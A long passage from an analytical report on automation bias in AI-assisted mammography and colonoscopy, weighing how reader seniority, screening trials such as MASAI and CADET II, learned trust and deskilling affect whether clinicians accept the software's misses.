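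This somewhat supports the idea that weaker readers benefit more, even after split sampling, but it does not show the large losses that Povyakalo and colleagues found among the best readers. The calibration result also lost statistical significance under two other measures of calibration, and neither result was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's sample.

Long practice may not improve calibration. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists with more years of experience were clearly more confident, but the link between years and unaided accuracy was not statistically significant. Years accounted for about half of the variation in confidence and less than a sixth of the variation in accuracy. The study was too small to rule out an improvement in accuracy, but its findings are a reason not to treat a senior reader's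 confidence as proof that they are right.

### Specialists and general radiologists

Specialism ought to help readers with some machine errors. In the brain-scan experiment, neuroradiologists resisted false alarms that misled residents, but they were also more senior, which may explain the difference.

Yu found no benefit from chest specialism, which is some evidence against this, but perhaps not much. Only 35 of the 136 radiologists were chest specialists. Chest X-rays are also routine work for most general radiologists, so specialists have less of an advantage on them than on scans of the brain's arteries. Their advantage on mammograms may fall in between, depending on whether the general radiologist reads thousands a year or hardly any.

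Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between radiologists and radiographers, so for an employer recording specialism, a professional title seems to be a poor substitute for asking what someone reads every day.

### Familiarity with the machine

A radiologist can have used several AI products without knowing the weaknesses of the one in use. Yu's survey asked about AI tools in general, and 73 of the 136 radiologists had used some. This experience brought no clear benefit, which shows that general acquaintance with AI is a poor predictor. The result is weaker evidence about familiarity with one program, partly because everyone in the experiment had some familiarity with the program being tested. Before starting, they saw 50 example patients with the AI's estimates and learned how accurate it was on various findings.

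The readers in the British trial also had training on the ImageChecker. Taylor and colleagues suggested that these readers might use the prompts better if they had more time to get used to them. This is more plausible for false alarms than for misses, because several readers in the 2004 experiment had used the ImageChecker before and still overlooked its extra misses.

In hospitals, radiologists come to agree with software more often over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who diagnosed blood clots in the lungs at an American health system. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged in the first year after it arrived, and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and the rate of agreement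 alone cannot show which.

The radiologists' years of experience had no clear relation to how often they agreed with the software. Even after five years of using it, some rejected half of its positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of its alerts agreed with 91 per cent of its positive findings, compared with 81 per cent for those who hovered over very few or nearly half.

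### Why seniority can matter for errors but not for overall benefit

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience did not predict which readers benefited from AI, whereas several experiments found that senior readers were better at resisting its mistakes. Both findings can be true, because Yu and colleagues measured the change in accuracy over all cases, including the many on which the AI was right, while the experiments concentrated on cases where it was wrong.

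Suppose the software is right on 90 of 100 cases and wrong on ten. It leads a trainee to correct nine of their own mistakes and make four new ones, while it leads a specialist to correct six and make one. Both make five fewer mistakes over the 100 cases, even though the trainee accepts four times as many machine errors.

If the software were wrong on half the cases and the two readers behaved as before, the trainee would have 15 fewer correct answers and the specialist about two fewer. The same difference in deference can therefore look very important in a test with many machine errors and disappear from the average when such errors are rare.

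The studies also compared different groups of readers. Yu's participants were all practising radiologists, and the researchers split them at six years' experience. In the experiments on seniority, the clearest differences were between trainees and specialists. Yu's result is a reason to doubt that a radiologist with 15 years' experience will benefit more or less than one with five, but it provides little evidence about residents.

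Yu and colleagues examined the effects of experience and of machine error separately. A more direct test of whether experience protects radiologists would be to check whether those with more experience lost less accuracy when the AI was badly wrong.

### What a manager can learn from a CV

A manager choosing someone to read with software can learn a little from a CV. Long service in breast screening suggests that the reader will make fewer needless recalls. Current specialist work suggests that the reader will recognise more false alarms, though the evidence for this is modest. Previous use of AI barely predicts whether the reader will benefit from it.

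Records of the reader's own accuracy are more useful, because readers in Yu's data who were more accurate without AI were generally also more accurate with it. But a reader who sees 45 cancers in a year and has a true sensitivity of 80 per cent could score anywhere from about 68 to 92 per cent by chance. Several years of results, or a test on cases with known answers, would give a better estimate.

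The manager needs to test a reader with and without the software to find out how many cancers the reader will miss because the software missed them. A CV or a record of unaided accuracy cannot show this. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring radiologists' responses to AI under realistic conditions before deciding who should have it. The test must include enough cancers that the software misses. Detecting a fall in one reader's sensitivity from 70 to 40 per cent would take around 40 such cancers, and detecting a fall from 50 to 35 per cent would take about 170. These figures come from a standard calculation that treats the two readings as independent and accepts a one-in-five chance of overlooking the fall.

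Few hospitals could do this for every reader. Pooling a whole team's results would be easier and would show whether the software's misses are a problem there, but not which readers are most at risk. A manager who wants to identify the most resistant readers should choose them using half of the cases and check the choice on the other half, because some of the top scorers in any single test will just have been lucky.

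## From accepted errors to harm: what screening trials and programmes show

To learn whether software harms patients, researchers have to weigh the mistakes it causes against those it corrects, and follow patients long enough to find out who had cancer.

### Weighing corrections against new mistakes

The *net effect* of a machine is the change in a reader's accuracy over all cases. The reader gains an answer when the machine is right, the reader would have been wrong alone, and the machine's output changes the reader's mind. The reader loses one when the machine is wrong, the reader would have been right alone, and the output misleads them. If the machine's errors are independent of the reader's, meaning that it is no more likely to fail on cases the reader finds hard, then

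net effect = P(machine right) × P(reader wrong alone) × P(corrected) − P(machine wrong) × P(reader right alone) × P(misled)

P(corrected) is the probability that correct output leads a reader who would have been wrong to the right answer, and P(misled) is the probability that wrong output leads a reader who would have been right to a wrong answer.

The readers in this table are invented.

| | Junior | Senior |
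|---|---:|---:|
| Right alone | 70% | 90% |
| Corrected, if wrong alone and the machine is right | 80% | 50% |
| Misled, if right alone and the machine is wrong | 63% | 20% |
| Net effect if the machine is right 95% of the time | +21 points | +4 points |
| Net effect if the machine is right 70% of the time | +4 points | −2 points |

For the junior with the better machine, the sum is

(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.80) − (0.05 × 0.70 × 0.63) = 0.228 − 0.022 ≈ 0.21

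Over 1,000 cases, the machine corrects 228 of the junior's mistakes and causes 22 new ones, while for the senior it corrects about 48 and causes nine. The junior accepts more than twice as many machine errors but still has a net gain five times as large. The senior remains a slightly better reader, at 94 per cent against 91.

The senior would do better to switch off the worse machine. Setting the two halves of the formula equal shows that a machine has to be right about 65 per cent of the time before it helps the junior, and about 78 per cent before it helps the senior. Although the senior is much harder to mislead, they need a better machine because they make few mistakes for it to correct.

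The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the reader and the machine miss cancers independently. In the British trial of the ImageChecker, the machine tended to miss the same cancers as readers working alone. The machine can neither correct nor cause a reader's miss when both would miss the cancer, so the overlap in that trial lowered the share of cancers open to each effect by about six percentage points. Both invented readers respond to correct output more often than to wrong output, so the overlap would reduce their gains more than their losses. With the worse machine, an overlap of that size would lower the junior's benefit by about one point and increase the senior's loss by about two.

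A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because so few of the women have cancer. Suppose that, for every 1,000 women screened, software leads a reader to clear five healthy women they would otherwise have recalled and to miss one cancer they would have found. Accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points, but if nine of the 1,000 women have cancer, sensitivity falls by 11 percentage points. Applying the formula separately to the women with cancer and the healthy women is safer.

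Even then, it measures decisions, not harm. Some of the cancers that screening finds are *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Low-grade ones may never cause illness, so finding one counts as a correction even though treating it may only harm the woman. Missing a slow-growing tumour may do little harm if the next screening round finds it. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening, so researchers use them to judge whether a programme's misses matter.

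### The American record with older software

American clinics quickly adopted CAD after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised payments for it in 2002. Their records show its effects over a long period of routine use.

Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 clinics in three states adopted the ImageChecker software. Specificity at those seven clinics fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, which is 30 more needless recalls for every 1,000 women without cancer, and their biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The seven clinics found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 examinations before adopting the software and 4.20 afterwards.

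Joshua Fenton and colleagues then studied more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 clinics in seven states for *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011). With CAD, the odds that a radiologist would correctly clear a healthy woman were 13 per cent lower. For a clinic with a specificity of 90 per cent, that means about 13 more needless recalls per 1,000 healthy women. Sensitivity to invasive cancer did not improve. The software also did not help radiologists find invasive tumours earlier. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*, neither the odds that a tumour was at stage I nor the odds that it was no more than 15 millimetres across differed significantly with CAD.

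The extra recalls would be expected if radiologists were acting on false prompts. The clinics' records cannot confirm this, because they show whether a clinic used CAD but not which spots CAD marked.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), the largest comparison on digital images, did not find the extra recalls seen earlier. It covered 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Specificity was 91.6 per cent with CAD and 91.4 per cent without. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way, though slightly more of the cancers found with CAD were in situ. The United States was spending more than $400 million a year on the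 software.

The most worrying result concerns 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, because only some of the sites where they worked had it. They caught 89.6 per cent of cancers without CAD and 83.3 per cent with it. The odds of catching a cancer were roughly half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

The same radiologists read with and without CAD, so differences in skill between users and non-users can't explain the gap. Sensitivity was lower with CAD but specificity was not, as the laboratory evidence on machine misses would also predict. But the women and the clinics differed between the aided and unaided examinations. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93 per cent of their examinations, and the whole group read only 45,990 without it. If cancer was as common in those as in the study's other unaided examinations,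 they included about 230 cancers, and the six-point gap amounts to about 14 of them. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and add that radiologists may have chosen to use CAD for the harder cases.

The American studies provide good evidence that the older software did little for patients, but much weaker evidence that it made radiologists miss cancers. They can't show whether CAD had failed to mark the cancers that radiologists missed while using it.

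### One reader with software against two without

The British trial CADET II tested whether software could replace the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports on the 31,057 women recruited at three English centres. For 28 of every 30 women, two readers examined the films without CAD and a single reader examined the same films with it.

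Readers found 227 cancers in the women whose films went through both double reading and single reading with CAD. Double reading detected 199 of these cancers, and single reading with CAD detected 198. Single reading with CAD recalled 3.9 per cent of women and double reading 3.4 per cent, a difference of five women per 1,000.

The two methods did not catch all the same cancers, however. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading with computer-aided detection* (2010), a follow-up to the trial, reports that both methods led to recall in 170 of the cases. Double reading alone caught another 29 cancers, and the single reader with CAD alone caught another 28. A programme that switched from one method to the other would have reported almost the same detection rate, even though about a quarter of the cancers were caught by only one method.

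Some of the differences between the cancers found by single reading with CAD and those found by double reading matched the software's weaknesses. CAD correctly marked every cancer that appeared as fine calcifications and 87 per cent of those that appeared as masses, but only half of those that appeared as a distortion of the surrounding tissue. Double reading caught more of the distortions. These made up only 6 per cent of the cancers, or about 14 women, so they are weak evidence that the single readers accepted the software's misses. The distortions may also have been hard to see, in which case a second reader would help whether or not the first had software.

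To separate these explanations, the trial would have needed a single reader without CAD. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, double reading finds 4 to 13 per cent more cancers than single reading. One reader alone would therefore have found roughly 176 to 191 of the cancers, so CAD probably added between seven and 22. This estimate is more favourable to CAD than the American finding, and it is compatible with the software having led the readers to miss a few cancers.

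The figures also leave out any cancer that both methods missed, including any that the software left unmarked and all the readers overlooked. The 227 cancers were only those that readers had found, so the reported sensitivity of about 87 per cent for each method is higher than it would be if interval cancers were included.

### MASAI and current software

The Swedish trial MASAI compared AI triage with ordinary double reading and counted interval cancers. Researchers randomly assigned women to the two groups, and the same 16 radiologists read for both. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

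In the two years after screening, 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) had an interval cancer, compared with 93 of 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000), according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, calls the 12 per cent reduction clinically relevant.

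The trial did not establish a reduction of that size, although one would matter. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more, so the AI system narrowly passed their test. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive tumours (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively, without a formal test.

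The clearest gain was in the cancers found at screening, 338 with AI and 262 without. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, and specificity was the same in both. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would apparently not have come to light within two years. Some will have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have needed treatment. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, screening with AI found 41 more cancers, 22 of them in situ.

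The extra cancers also inflate the sensitivity figure, because they increase both the number caught and the total. If the AI group had had the control group's total of 355 cancers and the same 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77 per cent, which is three points above the control group's instead of nearly seven.

### What MASAI's readers did with the scores

The designers of the MASAI trial tried to use automation bias, which most discussions treat as a hazard to avoid. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they showed radiologists the software's score for every examination. They expected low scores to make radiologists more relaxed, so that they recalled fewer women without cancer, and high scores to make them more suspicious, so that they missed fewer cancers.

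Their analysis of the first 80,000 women breaks down the AI group by score, apart from 306 examinations that the software could not process.

| Score | Radiologists reading | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists cleared most of the examinations that the software flagged as extremely suspicious. They had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Of the 490 flagged examinations, they cleared 301 and recalled 189. Of the women they recalled, 136 had cancer.

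Lång and colleagues conclude that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, since 1.5 per cent of women in each group had a needless recall. This is reassuring about false alarms but not conclusive, because the overall rate would also stay the same if high scores led to some needless recalls and low scores prevented as many, which is close to what the designers hoped for.

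The rate of needless recalls can't show whether radiologists accepted the software's misses, because an accepted miss produces no recall. Accepted misses would be most likely among the women who scored 1 to 7. A single radiologist, who could see the low score, read each of their examinations, and radiologists found a cancer in about one of every 5,000 of these readings.

The German study PRAIM (2025) also found more cancers with AI, without an increase in recalls. Its radiologists chose when to use the software, so hidden differences between the groups are more likely to have affected the results than in a randomised trial. The software alerted radiologists who were about to clear an examination it had classified as highly suspicious. Such an alert can help radiologists catch a cancer they have overlooked, but not one that the software has also missed.

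### Generalists, specialists and an extra check

Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a study by Matthew McCabe and colleagues that compared 60 general radiologists with 35 breast specialists as American clinics introduced an AI system. The generalists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The specialists' rate did not change significantly and was 4.76 per 1,000 with the system.

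The generalists had a median of 19 years' experience, against the specialists' 11. Offering the software only to readers with less than 15 years' experience would therefore have excluded many of the people who gained from it. The result fits the formula, since readers who miss more cancers alone leave more for the machine to correct. It also suggests that specialism predicts who those readers are better than years of experience does.

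This result also has a rival explanation. The system included what its maker calls a Safeguard Review. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated suspicious, the software sent it to a breast imaging expert for another look. Generalists presumably cleared more cancers that an expert would catch, so their detection rate could have risen even if the software had not improved their own reading. The published rates cover the whole system, including this review. The radiologists also knew that the review existed, which McCabe and colleagues say may have changed how many women they recalled.

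The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms at 109 sites (Axente, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*). Axente and McCabe both work for DeepHealth, which makes the software. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, but an independent team might have tried harder to separate the effect of the software from that of the expert.

The generalists' recall rate rose from 9.06 to 10.40 per cent. Taken at face value, the adjusted figures imply about ten extra needless recalls for each extra cancer found. Many women might think that a fair exchange. But McCabe and colleagues had no data on interval cancers or other missed cancers, so they could count the extra cancers found with the system but not any missed because of it. The safeguard does not prevent such misses, because a cancer that the software rates as harmless never reaches the expert.

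In McCabe's study, the system added a check to the single reader usually used in America. MASAI was a more demanding test because the system removed the second reader for 92 per cent of examinations, and screening still found more cancers.

### How a programme can lose cancers without noticing

MASAI's AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group. The new system might have caught 11 cancers that double reading would have missed, without missing any that double reading would have caught. It might equally have caught 40 and missed 29. MASAI can't show which, because each woman had only one kind of reading. In CADET II, readers judged the same women's films both ways, so its results could distinguish between such possibilities.

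The women most at risk from an accepted miss are also too few to affect the totals noticeably. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found six cancers in those scoring 1 to 7. Even if low scores made radiologists miss half of the cancers they could otherwise have found in women with those scores, they would have missed only six, or 0.15 per 1,000 women in the group. The confidence interval for the rate of interval cancers in the full trial runs from 1.23 to 1.92 per 1,000, which is too wide to reveal a difference of 0.15.

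The same arithmetic shows that this could do only limited harm. Even with half of those cancers lost, the AI group would have come out well ahead, because it found 41 more cancers than the control group. A health service could reasonably choose the system on that basis. It would still have reason to care about the six women, particularly if a cheap change to the display could save some of them.

Knowing that a woman had an interval cancer is not enough to tell why screening did not find it. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, between 16 and 25 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers would have shown such signs at screening. The rest may have been faint or not yet present. To show that a radiologist had accepted a machine miss, an investigator would need a visible tumour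 that the software had scored low. The investigator would also need evidence, which hospital records cannot provide, that the radiologist would have recalled the woman without seeing that score.

Other accepted misses never become interval cancers. A woman with a slow-growing tumour may notice no symptoms before her next screening appointment, when the programme finds the tumour and counts it as a success. By then, her diagnosis has been delayed by up to two years in Sweden or up to three in England.

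MASAI could still provide a better answer. The researchers never ran the software on the control group's mammograms. If they did, they could identify the cancers in each group that the software scored low and compare how many the radiologists caught. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's images so that they can analyse them again with newer software, but the old version would be better for this comparison because the radiologists saw its scores.

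The comparison would have limited power. In earlier studies, the same software gave 45 per cent of interval cancers a score of 10, which would leave about 45 of the AI group's 82 with lower scores. Adding the cancers that radiologists found among women scoring below 10 brings the total to fewer than 100, and many of these had scores of 8 or 9, which hardly count as machine misses. That is too few to detect a modest fall in sensitivity reliably, but about 35 cancers per group would be enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The reanalysis could therefore help show whether the laboratory effect occurs in a clinic at close to full strength. Part of any difference would still come from the lack of a second reader, because two radiologists read every examination in the control group.

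### Results by reader experience

None of these comparisons shows whether senior readers accept fewer of the machine's misses in real screening. McCabe's comes closest, but it groups readers by specialism rather than seniority and does not include the cancers that were missed.

The early American analysis of 43 clinics collected radiologists' years of experience and the number of mammograms they read each year, and adjusted for both so that a clinic with more experienced staff would not make its software look better than it was. This adjustment gives one average effect for all readers. Estimating the effect separately for junior and senior readers would have required many more cancers than the 156 in the analysis. Lehman and colleagues had a larger sample but no data on experience. They instead compared each radiologist's results with and without the software, which controls for seniority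 but does not show whether the software's effect depends on it.

MASAI could not examine the question because it had too few junior readers. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The one radiologist with no more than two years' experience could not read alone in the AI group. The trial's good results therefore apply to experienced readers, and a programme that relies on newer ones might not do as well.

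The trial also did not test the two-year rule. Lång and colleagues chose it to suit the staff they had, and they expect the qualification for reading alone with AI will need revision.

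## How long use of the machine changes the reader

Daily work with software may change a reader's experience in three ways, though the MASAI trial's two-year rule treats experience as something a reader gains and keeps. A reader who sees that the software is usually right may check it less, which is *learned trust*. A reader may lose the skill of finding faint tumours through lack of practice, and a trainee who has always had the software may never acquire that skill. Only the first change can be reversed right away, because the reader still has the skill to check.

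### What a reliable aid teaches

After the first year, radiologists at an American health system rejected far fewer of the blood clots their software flagged, but hospital records could not show whether they had stopped checking. Laboratory experiments can show whether readers still check, because the experimenter decides when the aid fails.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey put 88 engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening gauges and graphs. They had all learned to diagnose the faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

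Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail. Trust ratings rose while the aid was right and fell sharply when it failed. After an early failure, the ratings recovered slowly but never reached those of the students who had seen no failure.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that success makes people careless. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. Students who had seen no failure opened about 92 per cent of the relevant information, compared with 97 per cent for those who had. Neither figure changed significantly over two hours, which may be too short a time for people to become careless.

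Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it, but four of those five seem not to have taken it in properly.

### Showing people the machine's failures

If experiencing a failure makes people more careful, trainers could deliberately include one in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this on a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. They told all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students found out.

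In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, apparently because experiencing one miss had made the first group more alert to the aid's errors than the warning had.

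The training did not help students reject wrong advice. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of them accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students saw false diagnoses during training instead. They then checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

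On this evidence, CAD readers will not learn to search unmarked images from the false alarms they see all day. Training would need to include cancers that the software left unmarked, with feedback on each one the reader overlooked. In the simulation, an unnoticed fault soon pushed the system into a critical state, which alerted operators to what they had missed. A screening reader who misses a cancer gets no such signal at the time, and several readers in the 2004 ImageChecker experiment did not notice that the software was performing worse.

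It is uncertain how long the effect of such training would last. The students took their test straight after training, in which the aid had missed a fifth of the faults, so constant watching had been useful. A radiologist who goes back to hundreds of unmarked, healthy mammograms has good reason to relax again. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

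### Experienced endoscopists without the software

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

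Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced such software in late 2021, and from then on it switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to it.

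Before the endoscopists began using the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, but nobody had recorded how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The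 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming the software alone.

The results with the software make it more plausible that the later patients differed from the earlier ones. Using it, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had found earlier without it, even though the same product had raised detection by about a fifth in a previous randomised trial. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates would be low, and the rate with the software would still be the higher of the two, as it was. But the same pattern would appear if the endoscopists had become less attentive in general.

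The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest. Regression to the mean could explain why the best performers lost most, but not why the whole group's average fell. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

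Even if the software did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without it. That would be closer to learned trust carried over to work without the software than to a loss of skill.

### A Norwegian trial and a three-year record

If the problem is attention, it should disappear once the software is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had detection software, while they had it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of the 5,013 examinations in which the endoscopists found a growth of at least five millimetres.

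| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Each experienced endoscopist had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and each inexperienced one between 100 and 1,000. The inexperienced endoscopists improved with the software, and neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before.

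The inexperienced group's apparent lasting gain mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final period, the same three who had found the fewest growths at the start. After adjustment for this, the group's odds of finding a growth were almost unchanged (odds ratio 1.03). These doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

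For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the rate after removal runs from about 23 to 31 per cent. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one remains possible. The software had not helped these readers, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked it. People who never relied on an aid would have had little opportunity to lose skill through using it.

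The two studies are compatible if endoscopists who use the software on some days pay less attention on the others, but recover once it is permanently removed. A third study does not fit that explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, spent three years following a centre with the software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also moved between working with and without it. Detection did not decline in the rooms without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations.

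That study was not randomised, and other improvements over three years could have offset a loss. But it was larger and longer than the Polish study and measured much the same thing. Sánchez treats findings from a single before-and-after comparison as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, which seems right here. Detection software may make some experienced doctors perform worse when they work without it, but there is no good reason yet to expect this of most doctors. None of these studies lasted longer than about three and a half years, and none involved mammograms.

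### Trainees who start with the software

Senior readers learned to search images before the software arrived, whereas today's trainees may settle their doubts by looking at its output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten Romanian radiology residents with three to 12 months' experience of breast imaging to read 112 mammography examinations alone. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images with the AI's output and their own first answers, and could revise both their BI-RADS category and their confidence.

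The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7 per cent) and changed only their confidence in another 325 (14.6 per cent). They had to choose one of three reasons for each change.

| Reason given | Changed the category | Changed only confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in AI over initial judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

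About a third of the category changes therefore came from seeing something new in the image, and another third from trusting the AI. The 83 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Residents who kept the same category because the AI agreed with it could not select that reason, and may have chosen "trust in AI" as the closest option.

The residents' confidence improved much more than their answers. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70 to 81 per cent, while exact agreement with two breast specialists rose only from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent. Of the 216 category changes, 131 moved closer to the specialists' answer and 80 moved further away. The changes did help with the most important decision, whether to biopsy. Of the breasts that the specialists considered suspicious enough for biopsy, the residents put 72 per cent into category 4 or 5 before the changes and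 82 per cent after.

When the AI found nothing, residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. This resembles the false reassurance seen in CAD experiments, but is especially hard to justify here. The AI analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had *tomosynthesis*, which shows the breast in thin slices. A negative AI result therefore provides little evidence about a shadow that is visible only on the slices.

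Because no group reread the images without AI, some of the changes and extra confidence may have come from the rereading itself. The study also ended with the second reading, so it cannot show whether the residents learned anything. A resident might remember the overlooked finding and spot the next one unaided, or might learn to rely on the AI to point it out.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software with three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after qualifying. Those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found more of the flat growths that are easy to overlook, and spent about a minute longer inspecting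 the bowel.

If the software prevented people from learning, we would expect the opposite result. The boxes may have taught the trainees by marking growths they would otherwise have missed. But the researchers did not assign the trainees at random, and with three in each group, one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference. Having 6,000 patients makes the estimate for each endoscopist precise, but it does not make the comparison between training methods more reliable.

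### Measuring a reader who changes

A hospital cannot assume that its senior readers will always be able to catch the software's mistakes. Those who learned without software will retire, and their replacements will have learned differently. The replacements may be just as good or better, but the hospital cannot tell this from their years of service. It also cannot use an old test result to judge how carefully a reader checks after five years with reliable software.

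Results from everyday work with the software do not settle whether the reader's own skill has changed either, because they combine it with the machine's. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule practice with it switched off. They argue that doctors who do less of one task can give more attention to others, and that this is harmless as long as they can still cope when the software is absent or wrong. Readers whose job is to catch the software's misses rely mainly on that ability.

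The excess error rate can also mislead if the reader's unaided performance declines. Suppose the software misses 100 cancers, and a reader would catch 70 of them working alone but catches 50 with the software on. The excess is 20 percentage points. If five years later the reader catches 55 alone and 45 with the software, the excess has halved, although the reader now misses more cancers either way. A hospital needs to keep the original unaided result and compare later unaided results with it.

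The same few tests, repeated over the years, would help to tell the three processes apart.

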